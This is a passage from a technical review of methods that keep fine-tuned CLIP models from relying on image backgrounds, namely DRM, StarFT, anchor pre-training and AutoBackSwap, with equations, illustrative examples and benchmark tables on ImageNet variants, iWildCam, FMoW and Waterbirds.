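It is standard to replace the limit with a penalty, which gives the objective $R_s(\theta)+\lambda\max_d R_d(\theta)$. Li and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent for a suitable $\lambda$. Their proof assumes that the predicted probabilities can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of a network with a fixed architecture. The proof therefore motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee that the equivalence holds for such a network.

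Nobody can compute the worst-case risk over every possible domain. But if the domains vary enough, a classifier that uses non-core features will do badly in at least one of them, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk should use only core features. Li and colleagues therefore imagine an ideal classifier $p_c(y\mid x)$ that uses only the core features in an image, and they replace the worst-case risk with the loss on training images labeled by this classifier.

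This leads to two sets of prompts. For an image $x$ with true class $y_x$, the loss is

$$-\log \hat p^{\,\text{df}}_\theta(y_x\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{y}\tilde p_c(y\mid x)\,\log \hat p^{\,\text{cd}}_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The first term uses default prompts (df) and the true label. The second uses concept descriptions (cd) and a soft label $\tilde p_c$, which estimates the ideal classifier's output by spreading the probability over several classes. Both terms use the same two encoders. In practice the first term is FLYP's contrastive loss, so DRM with $\lambda=0$ is FLYP.

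Li and colleagues chose GPT-4's concept descriptions for the second term because the descriptions' affinities had followed the object much more closely than those of default prompts on Hard ImageNet.

### Turning descriptions into labels

Soft labels work badly if they are made by scoring the image against every description with the original CLIP and applying the usual softmax, because even descriptions of absent classes get sizeable affinities, and these differ between classes. For example, a vague description of a brown animal with four legs may fit almost any photograph from a wildlife camera.

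DRM corrects for this by comparing each affinity with those of training images that do show the class. Let $\xi(x,y)=\exp(A(x,t_y^{\text{cd}})/\tau)$, and let $m_y$ and $M_y$ be its lowest and highest values among the training images of class $y$. The normalised value is

$$\gamma(x,y)=\frac{\xi(x,y)-m_y}{M_y-m_y} .$$

The true class keeps its own normalised value as its probability. The other classes share what is left in proportion to theirs:

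$$\tilde p_c(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\gamma(x,y) & \text{if } y=y_x\\[4pt] \left[1-\gamma(x,y_x)\right]\dfrac{\gamma(x,y)}{\sum_{y'\ne y_x}\gamma(x,y')} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This example uses a photograph of a zebra in a task with three classes. The affinities below are invented, the temperature is 0.01, and each class minimum is low enough to ignore.

| Class | Affinity with the description | Highest affinity among images of that class | Plain softmax | Normalised value | Soft label |
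|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (true class) | 0.2700 | 0.2736 | 42% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cow | 0.2700 | 0.2860 | 42% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Horse | 0.2600 | 0.2830 | 16% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The plain softmax can't separate the zebra from a cow. But 0.27 is close to the highest score any zebra photograph gets with the zebra description, and well below what a good cow photograph gets with the cow description. After normalisation, the zebra gets 0.7 and the other two classes share the remaining 0.3 in the ratio 2 to 1. Normalised values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 would give the same labels, because only the ratio between the wrong classes' values matters.

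The exponential makes these labels very soft. At this temperature, an image needs an affinity within about 0.004 of the best in its class for its true class to get 0.7. The lowest-scoring image of every class gives its true class a probability of zero. That makes sense if the animal is barely visible, but it also means that the second term sometimes trains the model towards a wrong answer. (An image of another class can also score below every image of class $y$, which would make $\gamma$ negative, so an implementation presumably has to cut such values off at zero.)

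### Combining two classifiers

After training, the default prompts and the descriptions each define a classifier. DRM averages their probabilities:

$$\hat p^{\,\text{dual}}(y\mid x)=\beta\,\hat p^{\,\text{df}}(y\mid x)+(1-\beta)\,\hat p^{\,\text{cd}}(y\mid x),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Li and colleagues keep the default prompts because the setting helps when the core features are hard to see, as in their ski example. The probabilities in the next table are invented. $\lambda$ is 3, so the default prompts have a weight of 0.25.

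| Photograph | Default prompts, "skis" | Descriptions, "skis" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skis in plain view in a garage | 30% | 95% | 79% |
| Skis half buried on a slope | 95% | 40% | 54% |
| Slope with no skis | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Slope with ski-like tracks but no skis | 95% | 40% | 54% |

The combined classifier gets the first three photographs right, while each classifier alone gets at least one of them wrong. It can't tell the second photograph from the fourth, so using the slope helps only if photographs with a slope and unclear evidence of skis usually contain skis. Li and colleagues accept this condition and expect DRM to do best where non-core features are helpful more often than not.

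### What DRM improved

The main tests cover three kinds of distribution shift. Models fine-tuned on ImageNet are tested on five variants of it, including sketches and ObjectNet. In iWildCam, models must recognise wildlife in photographs from camera locations they haven't seen, and the score is F1 averaged over classes. For FMoW's satellite images, the out-of-distribution figure is accuracy in the world region where it is lowest. Each cell shows the in-distribution result followed by the out-of-distribution one, for a ViT-B/16.

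| Method | ImageNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 / 58.7 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |
| DRM | 82.0 / 63.2 | 54.1 / 40.0 | 68.7 / 45.9 |
| FLYP, averaged with original weights | 82.9 / 63.2 | 52.5 / 37.1 | 68.9 / 42.0 |
| DRM, averaged with original weights | 82.4 / 64.0 | 55.3 / 41.4 | 68.7 / 46.1 |

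DRM beats FLYP out of distribution on all three. On ImageNet, however, averaging FLYP's weights with the original CLIP's matches DRM out of distribution and keeps higher in-distribution accuracy. Results on the individual test sets also suggest that the ImageNet gain has little to do with backgrounds. On artistic renditions, DRM scored 77.8% and FLYP 71.4%, but the original CLIP had already scored 77.7%. On ObjectNet, which deliberately varies backgrounds, FLYP scored 58.7% and DRM 58.6%.

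The other two datasets are better evidence because weight averaging recovers much less there. New cameras bring new backgrounds, but they also change the lighting and other conditions, so the gain on iWildCam can't all be credited to backgrounds. Li and colleagues tested CLIP with erased objects and backgrounds before fine-tuning it, so their test doesn't show how much the fine-tuned score depends on the object.

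Their ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, used iWildCam and a larger ViT-L/14.

| Version | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| DRM | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| DRM without normalisation | 32.1 | 24.2 |
| True labels in place of soft labels | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| Only the soft-label term | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| DRM, predicting with default prompts only | 60.4 | 45.1 |
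| DRM, predicting with descriptions only | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| Two separately trained models, predictions averaged | 59.7 | 45.7 |

Without normalisation, the score falls to about half, far below plain FLYP. With true labels in both terms, DRM still beats FLYP by 3.2 points out of distribution, so nearly half of its 7.3-point advantage doesn't depend on soft labels.

Building the soft labels from default prompts would test core features more closely. Li and colleagues report 54.4 and 45.1 for this version, which supports using descriptions. But they report the same two figures for another variant, so one of the results may be a copying error.

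The descriptions don't have to be very accurate. The small language model Llama-3 8B got the colours of some animals wrong, but a ViT-B/16 still scored 39.2 out of distribution with its descriptions, compared with 40.0 with GPT-4's. However, GPT-4 wrote inaccurate descriptions for eye disease and breast tissue, and the method can't work on subjects CLIP has learned little about.

DRM needs no background labels. Descriptions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes cost less than $10, computing the soft labels took under three minutes, and training and prediction take about 20% longer than with FLYP.

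### When robustness costs average accuracy

On ImageNet, putting more weight on worst-case risk lowered average performance, as would normally be expected. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 4 improved the out-of-distribution score by 3.2 points and lowered the in-distribution score by 0.7. On iWildCam, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 3 improved the out-of-distribution score by 7.3 points and the in-distribution score by 5.8, and both fell slightly beyond 3. Li and colleagues found that training accuracy fell while validation accuracy rose as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 3, so the soft labels were also reducing overfitting.

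The trade-off therefore depends on how well the training set already represents the task. If a model has overfitted to a few hundred cameras, ignoring their backgrounds can help even on new photographs from the same cameras. But discarding the background lowers accuracy when it is a reliable clue in both training and use. Li and colleagues choose $\lambda$ on in-distribution validation images, which is practical but does not directly test the worst case.

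### Keeping fine-tuning from strengthening the background

*StarFT* aims only to keep fine-tuning from adding new background associations to those CLIP already has, which is a more limited goal than DRM's. It adds general phrases from a language model, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach", to the class prompts. For each image, it then compares the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP on captions that name the wrong class and a background.

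Let $q_i$ be the fine-tuned model's probabilities over these captions for image $i$, and $\tilde q_i$ the original model's. With $\mathcal L_C$ for FLYP's contrastive loss, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_C+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_i\,\|\,q_i).$$

The second term is a penalty that is zero when the two models agree. It would rise if, for example, fine-tuning made a beach raise the score for "crab" relative to "spider" more than before. The penalty leaves out captions that name the true class, so the model can keep learning the class itself.

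Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds without further training. Worst-group accuracy was 25.9% for the original CLIP, 21.5% after FLYP and 40.2% after *StarFT*. Average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%. Copying the original model's responses may not by itself explain the improvement over that model. One possible explanation is that ImageNet's many bird classes improved the model's recognition of birds, while the penalty kept the background's influence from growing as well.

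The wording of the penalty's prompts mattered surprisingly little. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on four of its variants, before two later refinements.

| Prompts in the penalty | ImageNet | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (FLYP) | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| Class names alone | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| Class names with random text | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| Class names with misleading features | 82.7% | 64.2% |

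Using random text gives 3.2 of the 3.6 points gained on the variants. Phrases about texture or image resolution also did slightly better on the variants than phrases about backgrounds. This fits Morelli and colleagues' finding that generic penalties recover most of the robustness. However, the ablation doesn't cover Waterbirds, where naming backgrounds should matter most.

Choosing the penalty's strength involves the same trade-off as in DRM. In the extended version of *StarFT* (2025), raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased average accuracy on the variants from 63.1% to 64.9% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 82.4%. *StarFT* scored 37.1 and 41.0 on the out-of-distribution parts of iWildCam and FMoW, only 0.5 and 0.9 points above its own FLYP baseline, while DRM gained 4.4 and 4.6 points over FLYP. *StarFT* needs ordinary labelled images and a list of phrases but no descriptions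 of the classes.

### Teaching the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Filtering the pretraining data can reduce errors on unusual backgrounds, but few users can retrain CLIP from scratch. Zaazou and Thomas instead add a short training stage between CLIP's pretraining and the user's task. Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training, relies on their finding that a composite image's embedding is close to the sum of the embeddings of its object and background.

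They found a similar pattern in text. For 5,000 word pairs such as "bird" and "swamp", they compared the embedding of a prompt containing both words with the sum of the two single-word embeddings. The average similarity was 0.90 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for BERT, a language model that interprets words in context.

These figures should be compared with a baseline, because CLIP's embeddings of different words already have an average similarity of 0.61. An unrelated prompt with that similarity to both words would score about 0.68 against their sum. CLIP's score is far above this baseline, while BERT's is only slightly above its own baseline of 0.72. The larger SigLIP 2 text encoder scores 0.85 against a baseline of 0.80, which is much weaker evidence of addition.

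If an image's embedding is roughly $o+b$, for its object and background, then averaging over many backgrounds should leave the object plus a constant. The method pastes one segmented object onto $K$ random scenes and averages the embeddings from the original CLIP:

$$a\;\propto\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(x_k)\;\approx\;o+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k$$

As $K$ grows, the last term approaches the average background, which is the same for every class and so favours none of them. The result $a$ is the object's anchor. In the second phase, the method pastes the object onto new scenes and trains the image encoder $f$ to map each resulting image $x$ to the anchor by minimising $1-\cos(f(x),a)$.

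The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION. The last two columns give results for a linear classifier trained on the embeddings, with 95% or 100% of the training birds on their usual background. The control model was trained on the same composites as the new method but learned from class labels.

| Image encoder | Zero-shot | 95% on usual background | 100% on usual background |
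|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Control | not reported | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Anchor pre-training | 72.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The 91.8% is impressive because the final classifier never saw a bird on the wrong background, although the encoder did. The encoder's training composites combined birds and scenes from the same sources as Waterbirds, with the correlation already broken. The control accounts for this exposure, and its result depends heavily on the starting model. With OpenAI's weights, the control reached 87.4% and anchor pre-training reached 91.1%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

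The anchors matter more on real photographs. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. But it fell to 11.7% and 7.1% in two tests on photographs of species pairs from CounterAnimal. With proper anchors, worst-group accuracy in those tests was more than 10 points above the original encoder's. This gain is encouraging because Qu and Xie's fine-tuning on pasted objects had mostly helped with other pasted objects.

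The method can also carry over to related classes. Training the encoder on vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes raised its worst-group accuracy in separating cars from trucks by 30 points. The method needs few objects. With 50 segmented birds, each on at least 16 backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was within 3 points of that with about 5,000 birds. Rough outlines also worked, but rectangular boxes lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

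This approach makes the encoder lose its knowledge of scenes. Training on birds cut its zero-shot accuracy from 81% to 1% on oceans and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. Such an encoder would be a poor choice for a general-purpose language model that has to describe whole photographs. The approach also can't remove a misleading feature that is part of the object itself.

### Swapping backgrounds during training

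Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, is more direct and leaves the loss unchanged. It separates each training image into object and background, fills the hole left in the background, and pastes objects onto backgrounds from other images. The classifier trains on these combinations with the original class labels. After training, classifying a new photograph requires no mask or extra computation.

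A small network finds the objects. For Waterbirds, it was trained on 287 images, about 6% of the training set, in which people had marked the patches containing the bird. The method picks each new background from the images of a randomly chosen class, so it needs no background labels. Filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of generated scenery lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Errors in the masks did little harm when they included some background, but a lot when they cut off parts of the bird.

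In their main tests, Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 with no text encoder. When every training bird had its usual background, ordinary training gave 33.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and AutoBackSwap gave 92.2%. The next-best method, which needs an exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%. These figures don't show how much the same training would help CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas's control comes closer, since it trained CLIP with labels on birds over random scenes. But its final classifier then learned from images in which bird type and background were perfectly correlated, so any background information that remained would have helped it fit those images.

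Fine-tuning doesn't always improve on zero-shot CLIP. On the generated dog pictures in Spawrious, zero-shot CLIP had higher worst-group accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained with AutoBackSwap in three of the six settings, in one case by 90.3% to 72.5%. The comparison is uneven because the CLIP model was much larger, but the ResNet-50 also had to overcome correlations in its training pictures that CLIP had never learned.
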